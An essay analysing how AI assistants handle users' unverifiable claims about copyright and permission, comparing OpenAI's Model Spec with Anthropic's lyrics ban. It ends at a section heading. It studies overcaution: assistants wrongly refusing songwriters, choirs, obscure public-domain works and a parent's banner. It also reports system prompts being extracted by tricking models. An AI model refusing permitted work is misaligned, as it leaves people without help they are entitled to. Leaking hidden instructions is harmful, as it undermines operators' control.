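# How AI assistants should treat users' claims about copyright and permission that cannot be checked

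## What users claim about rights, and what an assistant can check

People use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to translate chapters, correct poems, continue stories and write out song lyrics. These texts may be under copyright, which gives authors and their successors control over copying. Whether the law permits a particular request often depends on who the user is, what they have signed and whom they have asked for permission. The user can state such facts in a few words, but the assistant usually cannot confirm them.

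OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a case where a user asks for the lyrics to a named song by a named artist. The assistant declines to give the full text and offers to analyze the song's themes instead. OpenAI has revised the document twice since, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not concern copyright. The example does not cover what the assistant should do if the user replies, "I wrote it." If the user did write the song and still holds the rights, the assistant has refused to give a songwriter her own lyrics. But if the assistant gives way to false claims, anyone can get around the refusal, for any song, by claiming to have written it.

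A rights claim is a user's statement that a use of some content is lawful because of its status, its authorship, a licence or a permission. There are four main views on what an assistant should do with a rights claim that it cannot check. It could presume that the user has the rights, go by its own knowledge of the work, treat the claim as evidence and weigh it against what is at stake, or leave the checking to the service around the model. AI companies disagree. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have the rights to what they supply. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which contains the instructions that the company's chat service gives the model before the user's first message, bans reproducing lyrics, even lines that the user pastes in and describes as their own song.

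### Copyright in brief

Copyright protects original works that someone has written down, recorded or otherwise saved in a lasting form. In the United States, protection begins as soon as the work is fixed in that form and requires no registration, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics*. It covers songs, poems, novels, films, pictures and software, but not ideas, methods, titles, names, short phrases or a bare list of ingredients.

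The copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy the work, distribute copies, perform or display it in public, and make derivative works such as translations and adaptations. Anyone else needs permission to do these things unless a legal exception applies. Many requests to an assistant involve these rights, such as requests to print out a song's lyrics, which copies them, or to translate them, which adapts them. Discussing the song's themes does neither, which is why the assistant in OpenAI's example offers to do that instead.

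Copyright eventually expires, and the work enters the public domain, the body of works that copyright does not protect in a given country. Anyone may then reproduce, perform or adapt the work without asking, as Tucker explains in *Lifecycle of Copyright* (2025), on the US Copyright Office's blog. For works created since 1978, the American term is generally the author's life plus seventy years. A different rule applies to older published works, and it comes up most often when a user says that something is "old enough". These works had an initial term of 28 years and could gain another 67 by renewal, for a maximum of 95. Terms run to the end of the calendar year, under a section of the statute that appears in The Legal Genealogist's *The copyright clock keeps ticking* (2026). A book published in 1930 could therefore stay protected until 31 December 2025. Throughout 2026, works published before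 1931 are in the US public domain, and the cutoff moves forward one year each January.

The rule needs care with songs, because a single song can carry more than one copyright. The words and music of "Georgia on My Mind" (1930) are now in the public domain in the United States, but Ray Charles's later recording is not, according to LLRX's *January 1, 2026 is Public Domain Day* (2025), a guide by copyright scholars at Duke University. Old recordings have their own copyright term, and only those from 1925 entered the public domain in 2026. So a user's claim that a song is in the public domain may be true only of the sheet music, not of a particular recording.

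A user's claim that a work is in the public domain can also be true in one country and false in another, because each country applies its own copyright law to uses that happen there. British terms generally run from the author's death, not from publication. This is why the comic history *1066 and All That*, published in 1930, enters the public domain in the United States before it does in the United Kingdom, according to Everybody's Libraries' *The ever transforming public domain*. Other works become free in Britain first. Loughborough University's *Public Domain Day 2026* lists Thomas Mann, who died in 1955, among the authors whose works became free there in 2026. Those works include the German text of *Doctor Faustus*, published in 1947, which can remain under copyright in the United States until the end of 2042. An assistant often does not know which country its user is in.

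### Five kinds of claim

Rights claims come in five kinds. What separates them, for an assistant, is who is in a position to know whether they are true.

Whether a work is in the public domain in a given country doesn't depend on who is asking. It usually depends on the date of publication, of registration, or of the author's death. Sometimes it depends on the work's origin, since official works of the US government never had copyright, or on the author's choice, since creators can give a work up to the public with a tool called CC0. Anyone with the right records can check these facts without relying on the user's word, and a model may have learned them in training. But checking can be hard. One research assistant on the LLRX guide spent months in catalogues, archives and auction records to confirm that a handful of artworks were published in 1930, and models as well as people will make mistakes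 on hard cases like this.

"I made it" is a claim about the user, and it settles the matter only if the user created the work and still has the rights. People tend to confuse these two conditions. Under American law the author is the first owner, but if an employee writes something as part of the job, the law counts the employer as the author. Co-authors share an interest in the whole work. Authors can also sign their rights away, as songwriters routinely do. Concord Music Group (2026) and other music publishers, including Universal Music Corp. and ABKCO Music, Inc., sued Anthropic in January 2026. A songwriter who tells an assistant "I wrote it" may be telling the truth about a song that such a publisher owns. She may later regain the rights, since US law lets authors end some transfers after thirty-five years. Users know whether they created a work and ought to know whether they still have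 the rights, but some haven't read their contracts closely.

A user who says "I have a licence" is claiming that a rights holder has permitted specific uses of the work. The claim holds only if the licence came from the actual owner of the right, covers the use at hand, and is still in force. The parties know the licence's terms, and anyone can read the terms of a public licence, such as a Creative Commons licence on a web page. Among claims about private arrangements, this is the only one that users can often support with a document. An assistant can check whether an uploaded contract mentions translation, for example, but not whether the signature is genuine.

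"The owner said I could" is also, in law, a claim to a licence, but this kind of licence often leaves no record. A transfer of exclusive rights generally has to be in writing and signed, while the U.S. Copyright Office notes that nonexclusive permission requires no written agreement. If a poet tells a friend over lunch that he may set her poem to music, he has her permission, but only the two of them know about it, and no search or register will show it.

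Even when someone did give permission, that person may not have owned the rights. Over a copyright term of nearly a century, rights pass through sales, bankruptcies and wills. The original Fleischer Studios, which created Betty Boop, sold its rights in the 1940s. A later company of the same name tried to buy them back, but in 2011 an appeals court held that it did not own the copyright in the character because the chain of title was broken. Anyone who had obtained that company's permission in good faith would have been sincere but wrong about their rights.

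The last kind of claim, "the law allows this", covers quotation, parody, fair use and copies for disabled readers. A user who makes it concedes that the work is in copyright and that nobody gave permission. In the United States these exceptions are in sections 107 to 122 of the Copyright Act. Section 121, for example, lets certain organisations make accessible copies for people who are blind or cannot read print. Fair use, the best known exception, depends on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user takes, and the effect on its market. The claim therefore depends partly on the user's plans, which only the user knows, and partly on a legal judgement that nobody can be sure of until a court rules. A teacher who asks for a verse for a lesson on metre may have a good case. She probably doesn't if she then prints it on mugs, but the assistant would see the same request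 either way.

An assistant can use the conversation, any files in it, what it learned in training and, often, web search. These help a good deal in checking whether a work is in the public domain. They help less with "I made it". A registration certificate, where one exists, publicly records the names of the author and the claimant, but registration is optional, and even a perfect record establishes only that the song belongs to a certain person, not that this person is the user. If the user claims private permission, there is nothing to look up. OpenAI, explaining why it handles misuse of other people's content partly outside the model, concedes that the model "will often not have sufficient context at its disposal" to judge.

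### Supplied and recalled content

How much a user's claim about rights matters depends on where the text comes from. Supplied content is material the user puts into the conversation, such as pasted text or an uploaded file, while recalled content is material the model would produce from what it learned in training.

Suppose a user pastes in a twenty-line poem, writes "this is mine" and asks for a proofread. The assistant returns the poem with two commas moved. If the claim was false, the user has gained only a lightly corrected copy of a poem they already had. The claim made little difference, and the assistant could reasonably have proofread the poem without it.

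Now suppose the user gives the title of a poem by a living poet without pasting the text, writes "this is mine" and asks the assistant to recite it. Without that claim, the assistant would decline. If the claim is false and the assistant accepts it, someone who may never have had the poem receives a complete copy.

The assistant also has different evidence in the two cases. An unpublished poem that the user wants proofread is not in the training data, so the assistant has only the user's word. A poem that the model can recite has circulated widely enough for the model to learn it, usually with a name attached. The assistant can compare the user's claim with that name, even if it cannot tell whether the name is the user's.

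OpenAI bases a rule on this difference. Its models may translate, summarise, reformat or correct material that the user has directly provided, even if they would otherwise have to withhold it. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains little from having it transformed, and that ordinary software can fix spelling. A title or link does not count as providing the material, so the model may not use one to fetch text it would otherwise withhold. The rule therefore treats text from the web like recalled text, although strictly it is neither supplied nor recalled.

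The argument is strong for proofreading but weaker for some other jobs on the same list, because it is only about access, and copyright also gives the owner the exclusive right to adapt the work. If someone pastes in a chapter of a new novel and asks for it in Spanish, the assistant would be giving them a version they didn't already have, and they may intend to sell it.

The border between text the user supplies and text the assistant recalls is also not always sharp. A user can paste one line of a famous song, claim to have written it, and ask the assistant what comes next. The assistant recalls the second line, and after a few rounds it has written out the chorus. Anthropic's rule about lines that arrive one at a time would stop this, but it would also stop a real songwriter who works line by line.

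### The two errors and who pays for them

An assistant that cannot check a user's claim about rights will sometimes be wrong. A wrongful refusal is declining to help a user who was entitled to the use, and a wrongful compliance is helping a user who was not. Anthropic uses the broader term "over-refusal" for refusing benign prompts of any kind.

A wrongful refusal harms the user. Consider an American choir director who asks Claude Fable 5.1 for the words of "Georgia on My Mind". The system prompt from September 2026 permits lyrics first published before 1929, but since January the American public domain has included lyrics published before 1931, so a model that follows its instructions will decline to reproduce lyrics that anyone may use. The director will quickly find them elsewhere, but a blind student who needs a textbook in another format may have nowhere else to go. Wrongful refusals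 also harm the public, though this is hard to see because the harm consists of things that people did not make. The LLRX guide gives an example from outside AI. The makers of a 2023 Spider-Man game reportedly removed the Chrysler Building because of a copyright claim, although American copyright does not protect buildings of that age. If the story is true, the guide says, it is a case of copyright overreach or "overly cautious avoidance".

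If an assistant wrongly complies, the rights holder loses control of a copy and perhaps a fee. The user may be infringing, and the company behind the assistant may also face a claim, depending on the rules of liability. The size of the loss varies enormously with the work. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) objected that the first version of OpenAI's document treated song lyrics and paywalled articles alike. He had found the full words of the *Ghostbusters* theme on the open web in five seconds, whereas a paywalled article is by definition not freely available from its publisher. The objection seems right about the user, who gains very little from a chatbot's copy of the lyrics, but less clearly right about the publisher. A lyrics site may pay for what it displays, and a reader who gets the words from an assistant never visits it.

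The two groups also differ in what they can do about their losses. Music publishers can sue, while the choir director can at most try another assistant. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, pointed out that Anthropic added its paragraph on lyrics within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing the company, and he doubted that this was a coincidence.

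## The view that users should be presumed to have the rights to what they supply

An assistant could presume that users are entitled to have it work on any text they supply, whether or not they make any claim about rights. The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec includes this presumption and the reasons for it.

OpenAI has since rearranged the document. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an edition of 29 October 2026 built around values such as harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the release note lists new guidance on context, memory and oversight but nothing on copyright. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". Release notes can omit small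 edits, so details of the copyright rules may have changed, but nothing in these accounts suggests a change of policy.

### What the rule allows

OpenAI classes some material as "restricted", meaning that its models must not produce it however good the reason. This includes instructions for making weapons and private facts about people. It also includes copyrighted work, because the rule on respecting creators is under the same heading. The rule on supplied content makes an exception for material that the user pastes in, allowing tasks such as translating, summarizing, correcting, paraphrasing, classifying and encoding it.

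Everything in the answer must come from what the user supplied, and the assistant may not create or infer missing parts. If someone pastes the first verse and chorus of a famous song and asks for a clean copy with the second verse restored, the assistant may tidy the pasted lines but may not add the missing verse. It also may not supply the next line when a user pastes one line and asks what follows. A link does not count as supplied text, so the assistant may translate a pasted newspaper article into Polish but may not provide a paywalled article when the user pastes only its address.

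When a user supplies content, OpenAI tells the assistant to "assume that the user has the rights and permissions to provide the content". Read narrowly, these words cover only handing the text over, but the presumption must also cover the task the user asks for, because it would be useless if the assistant accepted a page and then refused to translate it. It need not cover everything the user might do with the result. Someone who owns a paperback, for example, may show a page to a translator without having any right to sell the translation.

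The closest worked example concerns privacy. A user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The assistant makes the spreadsheet without asking how the user got the directory, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation.

The presumption does not protect users who indicate illicit intent. A separate rule, which the exception does not override, tells the assistant to refuse them, even if it would give the same help to someone else. So the assistant should translate a chapter into Spanish for a user who pastes it in, but presumably not if he adds that he will sell the translation without the author's knowledge. OpenAI does not explain what the assistant should do when the warning is in the text itself, such as a copyright notice on the first page.

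### The reasons for presuming

The best argument for the presumption is that copyright is automatic, so it covers nearly every email, essay and report that people paste into an assistant. Hardly any of this work is registered, and much of it has several authors or belongs to an employer. An assistant that required proof of rights before working on protected text would have to require it even to correct a cover letter. Some presumption is therefore unavoidable, and people can reasonably disagree only about how far it should extend.

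OpenAI gives more specific reasons, chiefly that the user already has the text. It adds that other tools can do some of the same tasks, for example encoding, formatting, spell-checking and translation. It also permits paraphrasing and summarising but does not name them among these tasks. The argument for allowing a paraphrase therefore has to rest mainly on the user already having the text, which is a weak reason when the paraphrase is meant to make someone else's text unrecognisable.

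OpenAI also points to its terms of use, which forbid customers to violate other people's rights. Agreeing to those terms is weak evidence that a particular user has the rights to what they supply, since a person willing to infringe copyright will also agree to terms they mean to break. The terms do give the company grounds to act against an account afterwards. Whether they shift legal liability is a separate question.

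The model usually lacks the context to judge whether users have the rights to what they supply, but the service around it may have more. A request to translate one chapter looks innocent. If the same account submits forty novels in a week, that pattern is visible only in the account's history. OpenAI says it may block specific requests, monitor for unusual activity and respond to reports of unauthorised content, but it doesn't give the details in the Model Spec. How much the presumption harms rights holders therefore depends partly on how well OpenAI does these things.

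The presumption also fits the rest of the Model Spec. OpenAI forbids its models to make enforcing law or morality a goal of their own, and questioning people about their rights to a manuscript would be a form of enforcement. OpenAI also tells its models never to refuse unless the rules require it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the framework as putting user and developer control first, within clear boundaries.

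### Songs the model would have to recall

The presumption covers only what the user supplies. For everything else, OpenAI's one-sentence rule on creators requires the assistant to respect them, their work and their intellectual property rights while trying to be helpful. The rule has root authority, the highest level, so neither users nor the developers who build products on the model can switch it off. OpenAI gives two examples. One is the request for lyrics to a song that OpenAI labels as not in the public domain. In the other, a user links to a 2020 news article about COVID, and the assistant replies that it cannot bypass paywalls and asks what information the user is looking for.

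An example from the part on conflicting instructions comes closer to a rights claim. A developer tells the model that it is a library assistant and can output any book in full. A user asks for *The Tale of the Four Clever Bunnies*, and the assistant declines and offers a summary or a list of characters. A real library might hold a licence for the book, but the developer does not mention one and the assistant does not ask.

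No user in these examples claims to own the work, and OpenAI's text allows two readings of the songwriter's request. On a strict reading, the assistant should refuse her. OpenAI allows no exception for restricted material beyond transforming supplied text, and it explicitly rules out "good cause" exceptions. Users also rank below developers, whose word did not help in the library example. On a more generous reading, the songwriter is not asking for an exception, because the rule protects creators and giving a creator her own words does her no wrong. "I wrote it" is then a statement of fact that settles whether the rule applies at all. OpenAI also tells its models to follow the spirit of their instructions as well as the letter, which supports this reading.

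The 2026 edition of the Model Spec may give this view some support. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment in situations that a model's instructions do not explicitly address. Newsroom America reports a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. A user whose earlier conversations show her drafting the song has better evidence than a stranger with a one-line claim. But Mowshowitz notes that the new text puts more emphasis on violations of applicable law when it explains the purpose of root-level rules, which favours strictness.

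Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new edition is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This also applies to the 2025 copyright examples. A model can work out from the rule alone that it should not help a stranger get past a paywall. It would learn more from an example in which a songwriter who has lost her notebook asks for lyrics she says she wrote. Mowshowitz's earlier *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* described the document as a chain of command with specific rules attached, and such a design depends heavily on its examples where the rules don't settle a case.

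### Questions about intent, and claims that anyone could make

OpenAI discourages the sort of questions the assistant could ask the songwriter. OpenAI says the assistant should typically comply when a user's purpose is unclear and nothing else forbids the request, and should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. In its example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The assistant calculates the volume and adds a safety warning. Asking whether the user plans to build the bomb counts as a violation.

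OpenAI does not give its reason, but a plausible one is that when an answer decides the outcome, a dishonest user can work out what to say, so the question mainly catches people who are candid or careless. "Did you write this?" is about the past, so the ban does not literally cover it, but it has the same defect. Questions that help the assistant find another way to be useful are fine. For example, when a user wants a mayor's personal phone number, the assistant refuses first and then asks about the purpose so that it can suggest an official channel.

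In an example on political persuasion, OpenAI discounts what users tell the model about themselves. A user who describes himself as a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the assistant to talk him out of voting for a candidate he is considering. The assistant may give general arguments for the other side but may not tailor them to him. OpenAI explains that a manipulator could otherwise get around the ban by posing as the person he wants to persuade. Yet the assistant does give a list of common shoplifting methods to a user who claims to run a small shop, although OpenAI accepts that a thief could misuse it.

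The two cases seem to differ in how much a liar would gain. A thief who told the shopkeeper's story would get only a list without detailed instructions, while someone who falsely told the father's story would get the targeted persuasion that OpenAI prohibits. A request to proofread a pasted poem resembles the shopkeeper's, and a request for the assistant to recall lyrics resembles the father's, since anyone could get any song by saying "I wrote it". This is the strongest support for the strict reading, and it is compatible with presuming that users have the rights to text they supply. The strict reading means refusing a real songwriter who asks for her own lyrics, but if she still has the words she can paste them in, and the presumption then covers her.

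### A manuscript, a textbook and a watermarked photograph

The presumption works best with an unpublished manuscript. Suppose a user pastes in three chapters of a novel and asks the assistant to fix the grammar. No catalogue lists the book, the author has probably registered nothing, and a demand for proof would delay the work without exposing many thieves. A member of a writing group could still paste in a friend's chapters and ask for a paraphrase to pass off as his own. A defender of the presumption can answer that the thief already has the chapters and that the friend can object if the book appears, but the assistant would still save the thief months of rewriting by hand. However, an honest author who wants a fresh version of her own draft makes the same request. The assistant cannot tell the two apart, and a ban on paraphrase would hurt every honest author who wanted one.

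A user who uploads a scanned textbook almost certainly doesn't own the copyright, but may still have permission to use it. Suppose a student uploads 400 pages, with a publisher's notice on the second, and asks for plain text with proper headings. OpenAI's wording is "rights and permissions", and the student may have a licence or be able to rely on fair use. A critic can fairly object that the assistant would be ignoring the notice, but the notice only confirms that a publisher claims the copyright. It doesn't settle whether this student may convert her copy. If the notice also forbids scanning, the assistant should treat that as information about the book, because under OpenAI's rule on uploaded files, instructions inside a file have no authority over the model by default.

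The size of the job is more troubling. A clean text file is easier to share than a bad scan, so the conversion gives the student something more useful than she brought, and it would do the same for a pirate. OpenAI tells its models to comply with "limited requests" to transform material, but it doesn't specify a number of pages. A chapter for a screen reader surely qualifies. The whole book might not, though a blind student needs the whole book as much as anyone. The ban on filling gaps, which makes better sense for a weapons recipe with a missing step, is also awkward here. If page 212 is missing, the assistant must not supply it from memory, but any program that turns scans into text has to guess at smudged words, and nobody would consider that piracy.

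The presumption is weakest when a user uploads a photograph with a stock agency's watermark and asks the assistant to remove the mark. OpenAI's rule does not mention watermarks, and the tasks it lists all concern text, but its principles suggest that the assistant should refuse. If the mark is opaque, the file does not contain the picture underneath, and the assistant would have to invent it. The argument from access also fails, because the agency shows the marked picture for free and sells the clean one. The user is asking for the version the agency sells, which is close to the paywall example.

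Defenders of the presumption even here can cite a photographer whose hard drive has failed and who has only the watermarked proofs from her website. A refusal would wrong her. But most people entitled to the unmarked picture can get it elsewhere, photographers from their files and customers by downloading what they paid for, and anyone can type "it's my photo". OpenAI tells its models to decline when a user wants prohibited help towards a permissible goal, and to suggest another route. In its example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the assistant offers help with an appeal. With the photograph, the assistant could suggest asking the agency for the licensed file.

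## The view that an assistant should rely on its own knowledge, not the user's word

An assistant could also disregard what users say about their rights and decide from what it knows about the work. Anthropic took this approach to song lyrics on 1 September 2026, in the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, then its most capable public model. The prompt applies to Anthropic's own chat service on the web and on phones. Developers who build on the model write their own instructions, so a songwriting tool that runs on Claude doesn't have to follow Anthropic's prompt.

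### The rule on lyrics, clause by clause

Anthropic bans Claude from reproducing song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles, "in whole or in part". The ban covers a song's last lines, its chorus or hook, and a melody written out note by note. It applies to excerpts of any length, including a two-line epigraph. The paragraph setting out the ban doesn't mention copyright, and it makes no exception for fair use, a licence or the owner's permission, so Claude refuses even a choir that has paid for a licence.

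The ban also covers lines that a user pastes in "one at a time" and calls their own song, which stops people from getting Claude to reproduce a hit song line by line. But it is unclear whether the ban applies to a songwriter who pastes in her whole draft at once. Claude can return her draft with the spelling fixed if the clause bars only the line-by-line method, but not if it covers her draft like any other song lyrics. Under either reading, Claude can write her a new second verse, since that doesn't reproduce any lyrics.

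Once Claude has declined, it must keep declining "narrower or reworded versions" of the request for the rest of the conversation, and offer to describe or analyze the work instead. A user who meets a refusal and answers "I wrote it" has probably just reworded the request. The lyrics clause applies to mistaken refusals as much as correct ones. Anthropic worded a similar rule about weapons more carefully in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the prompt for a model one tier below Fable. Under that rule, an emotional appeal should not reverse "a correct earlier refusal". The lyrics clause at least expires with the conversation, so a user can open a new one and try again. This helps some honest people and delays dishonest ones by a few seconds.

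Song lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt. Anthropic's examples are a Shakespeare sonnet, a Keats ode and the Italian libretto of a Puccini aria. The exemption leaves out passages from books, so on a literal reading Claude may not recite a page of Jane Austen, which is probably an oversight. Claude relies on what it knows to date a work, "rather than the person's say-so", and declines when unsure.

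The 1929 cutoff was correct in 2024 but is two years stricter than American law in 2026, and the gap will grow to three years in January 2027 unless Anthropic changes the number. The company may have wanted a margin for error, or someone may have copied an old figure. The gap affects users like the choir director who wants "Georgia on My Mind", a song whose date a model could easily get right. A cutoff date also excludes newer works that are free to use for other reasons, such as a poem whose author released it under CC0 last year.

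### Pictures, where "it's mine" counts

Anthropic applies the same ban to pictures, including any Claude draws by writing code. Claude may not reproduce a specific artwork, album cover, poster, logo or product design. It may not draw a known character in any pose or style, although it may write stories about one. Public-domain works are exempt, with no cutoff date, so Claude may copy a poster from 1930 if it is in the public domain but not a lyric from the same year. "A person's own artwork or logo" is also exempt.

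Claude usually has only the user's word for who owns a logo. Suppose a baker uploads a photograph of her shop sign and asks for a clean digital version. Claude has never seen the sign and she says it is hers, so the rule lets Claude draw it. If she uploaded the Nike swoosh and said the same thing, Claude would recognise it and should decline. In practice, Claude accepts a user's claim about a picture unless it conflicts with something the model knows, but gives no weight to a claim about song lines pasted one at a time, even if the model has never seen the lines before.

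Anthropic does not explain the difference. One reason may be that a famous logo is easy to recognise, while a single line about missing someone could come from many songs or none. Others may be that small businesses often need logos redrawn and that music publishers are suing Anthropic over lyrics. But none of these reasons explains why the model should treat a complete song it doesn't recognise more strictly than a drawing it doesn't recognise.

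### What changed during 2026

Anthropic's published instructions had no such rule in June. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the prompt for the previous Fable model, has no paragraph on lyrics or on drawing characters. It refers to the subject only by listing an "ip_reminder", presumably for intellectual property, among the messages that Anthropic may send the model when a classifier, a program that scans conversations for particular kinds of content, detects such content. Anthropic did not publish the reminder's text.

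However, the published prompt was only part of what the model received. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* describes a longer version that people obtained by tricking the model into reciting its instructions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz discussed a prompt extracted in June that included a section on copyright. He thought these instructions were "overkill" and guessed that repeating them so insistently did more harm than Anthropic realised.

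The leaked instructions already dealt with copyright in June, so Anthropic's concern with the subject predates the late-summer news of the lawsuit by Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell. Willison had suggested, based on the timing, that the suit prompted the September paragraph. It could still explain why Anthropic put a ban on lyrics, with a clause about users' own songs, into the published prompt. Willison guessed that Anthropic added the rules on drawing because Fable may now draw well enough with code for copying to become a problem, even though Anthropic has no dedicated image generator.

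Anthropic did not add the paragraph to every model's prompt. The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November, which appeared more than two months after the Fable 5.1 prompt, has nothing like it. Opus 5 should decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", and a verse of a pop song hardly does that. Users can switch models mid-conversation, so someone refused by Fable 5.1 could make the same request to Opus 5. Opus 5 may refuse too, since the "ip_reminder" is also on its list and it may have unpublished instructions.

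Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on the same day (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A Chinese news report (凤凰网, *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了*, 2026) compares the 31,881-character prompt that Anthropic published for it with a 953,659-character version that a hacker known as Pliny extracted. Most of the extra text is manuals for tools and tasks, but the rules on behaviour, memory and safety alone take up about 196,000 characters, six times the length of the published prompt. The report covers rules on deleting files, payments and memory but does not mention copyright, so it is unclear whether Fable 5.2's prompt still contains the lyrics paragraph.

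Willison found a similar gap with Fable 5.1. The model described detailed rules for ending abusive conversations that are not in its published prompt. When he asked where they came from, it replied that separate blocks of instructions, including some on web search and citation, follow the core text. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one fits the leaks. Users who read Anthropic's published prompt therefore cannot be sure it contains all of Claude's rules on copyright.

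### The case for disregarding the claim

Anyone can type "I wrote it" in two seconds without penalty, and the words look the same whether they come from the songwriter or from someone planning a karaoke night. If the claim unlocked lyrics, it would work as a password, and it would not stay secret for long. According to 凤凰网, Pliny extracted the Fable 5.2 prompt little more than two hours after the model's release. At first, most people who typed the phrase might be songwriters. Once word got around, most would be people who wanted lyrics, and the claim would no longer help the assistant tell them apart.

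Anthropic distrusts other statements that users can easily make. It warns its models that a user can add text and present it as Anthropic's, and that real messages from the company never loosen restrictions. 凤凰网 reports that the leaked instructions forbid Claude to transfer money or enter real passwords even when the user explicitly authorises it. In its weapons rule for Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that a specification is "the same artifact" whatever purpose the user gives for it.

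That reasoning applies better to weapons than to songs. Plans for a bomb are dangerous no matter who has them, so Claude can disregard a false story about a bomb without missing anything that bears on the danger. But whether copying a lyric infringes copyright depends on who makes the copy and what the owner has agreed to. If Claude disregards a user's true statement that they wrote the lyric, it ignores the fact that makes the request lawful.

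The case for relying on the model's knowledge is strongest for dates. People often sincerely but wrongly assume that a song from 1935 must be out of copyright because it is old. A model may have learned the publication date from many sources, which gives it better evidence than the user's word, provided that it dates works accurately. It has no comparable evidence for authorship. A model may know that Dolly Parton wrote "Jolene", but it cannot know whether the user is Dolly Parton, so relying on its own knowledge means assuming that the user is somebody else. That assumption is almost always right for "Jolene", but for a song the model has never seen it is a guess, and probably a bad one, since most people who paste in an unknown song and call it theirs have no obvious reason to lie.

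A fixed rule also treats people alike, whereas an assistant that judges users' stories will tend to favour those who tell them well. A teenager who really wrote the songs may be less convincing than a practised liar. Anthropic can also check whether the model follows a flat ban by searching its answers for known lyrics, but nobody can tell from a transcript whether the model was right to accept a user's claim. However, the rule can be hard to predict, because users cannot see the model's confidence in a date, and that confidence may vary from one attempt to the next.

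### Songwriters, obscure works and users abroad

Songwriters who want help with their own work have the best complaint about the ban. A songwriter stuck on a chorus naturally pastes a line, tries a change, and asks to see the chorus with the new line in place. Claude can still comment on the rhythm or suggest a new line, but it is awkward to work with an editor who can never show her the full chorus. The ban also has little benefit, since she already has the lines whether or not she wrote them.

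Anthropic could adopt OpenAI's narrower rule, which lets the model work on lines the user supplies but not add missing ones. Defenders of the ban can reply that Claude may break such a rule without noticing. If the user pastes the first line of a real song and asks for a second, Claude may produce the real second line as though it were its own suggestion. This problem is serious enough to justify some caution when Claude has only one line to go on. It is much less serious when the user asks Claude to correct a complete draft it does not recognise, because there are no missing lines to fill in.

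The model would handle such cases better if Anthropic told it what the ban is for. If the purpose is to protect songwriters, helping one with her own draft is harmless. If it is to keep lyrics out of Claude's answers for legal reasons, even her own lines are a risk. Fable 5 raised this kind of problem in a critique of its June prompt that Judd Rosenblatt shared and Mowshowitz largely endorsed. One of its headings was "Rules ship without their reasons, and that's why they don't generalize." In another, it advised Anthropic to label which rules are about morality and which are about managing risk. The September paragraph on lyrics gives no reason for the ban and doesn't label it as either kind.

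The instruction to decline when unsure puts obscure works at a disadvantage. Suppose an organist pastes in a hymn from an 1887 parish hymnal and asks for a copy in modern spelling. Claude has never seen the hymn and cannot date it, and her word doesn't count, so it should refuse, although it would recite a well-known poet like Keats. She could upload a scan of the title page, which is more than "say-so", but Anthropic does not tell Claude what to do with documents.

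Anthropic has a better method for children's medicines. Opus 5 must look up the product's label if it can search the web, and must not give a dose from memory if it can't. Under a similar rule for songs, Claude would search a library catalogue before declining. The phrase "what it knows" may include the results of a search, but the paragraph does not require one.

For users outside the United States, a single cutoff date can allow too much or too little. Noël Coward published "Poor Little Rich Girl" in 1925, so under the cutoff Claude may give its words to a user in London, although Coward died in 1973 and British copyright in the song lasts until the end of 2043. Claude should refuse a teacher in Dublin who asks for "The Circus Animals' Desertion", which W. B. Yeats published in 1939, although Yeats's poems have been out of copyright in Ireland since 2010. Anthropic could fairly answer that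 Claude often doesn't know where a user is, and that one date is easier to apply than every country's laws. That is a good reason to have a default, but a weaker reason to ignore a teacher who says she is in Dublin, since few people would think to lie about that.

Evidence of wrongful refusals consists mostly of complaints in online discussions. One user reported that Claude would not translate even a single verse of "Tu vuò fà l'americano", an Italian song from the 1950s. The song is still under copyright, so the refusal may not have been wrongful. In a clearer case, a user asked Google's Gemini for the words of a song it had just generated and reported that it declined because lyrics are copyrighted. Such anecdotes show that these mistakes happen but not how often, and people rarely write to a forum about a refusal that seemed fair.

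### The birthday banner

Anthropic illustrates the rule on pictures with a parent who asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog because their son "loves that little guy". In the model answer, Claude identifies the hedgehog as Sonic, declines to draw him, and makes a banner with a skateboarding axolotl instead. The parent doesn't claim any rights to the character, and doing so wouldn't have helped. The boy wanted Sonic, and a single banner for his party seems unlikely to harm Sonic's owner.

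Anthropic can reply that Claude answers many such requests and cannot tell a parent's banner from one that a shop will print and sell. People also buy licensed party banners. But this is a stronger reason to refuse the shop than the parent, and a ban on every known character applies equally to both.

Willison gave Fable 5.1 the same request. It declined in almost the same words as Anthropic's example and offered the same skateboarding axolotl. His test confirms that the model follows the prompt when a request matches the example exactly, but it reveals little about how the model treats other parents and other characters. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, found that examples "tend to constrain" the newer models. Anthropic now relies less on hard prohibitions and more on context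 for its coding tool. The two policies can coexist because a coding tool carries less risk of legal claims from music publishers, but Shihipar's experience suggests that a shorter rule and a stated purpose might be enough for Claude.

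## The view that a claim is evidence to be weighed against the stakes

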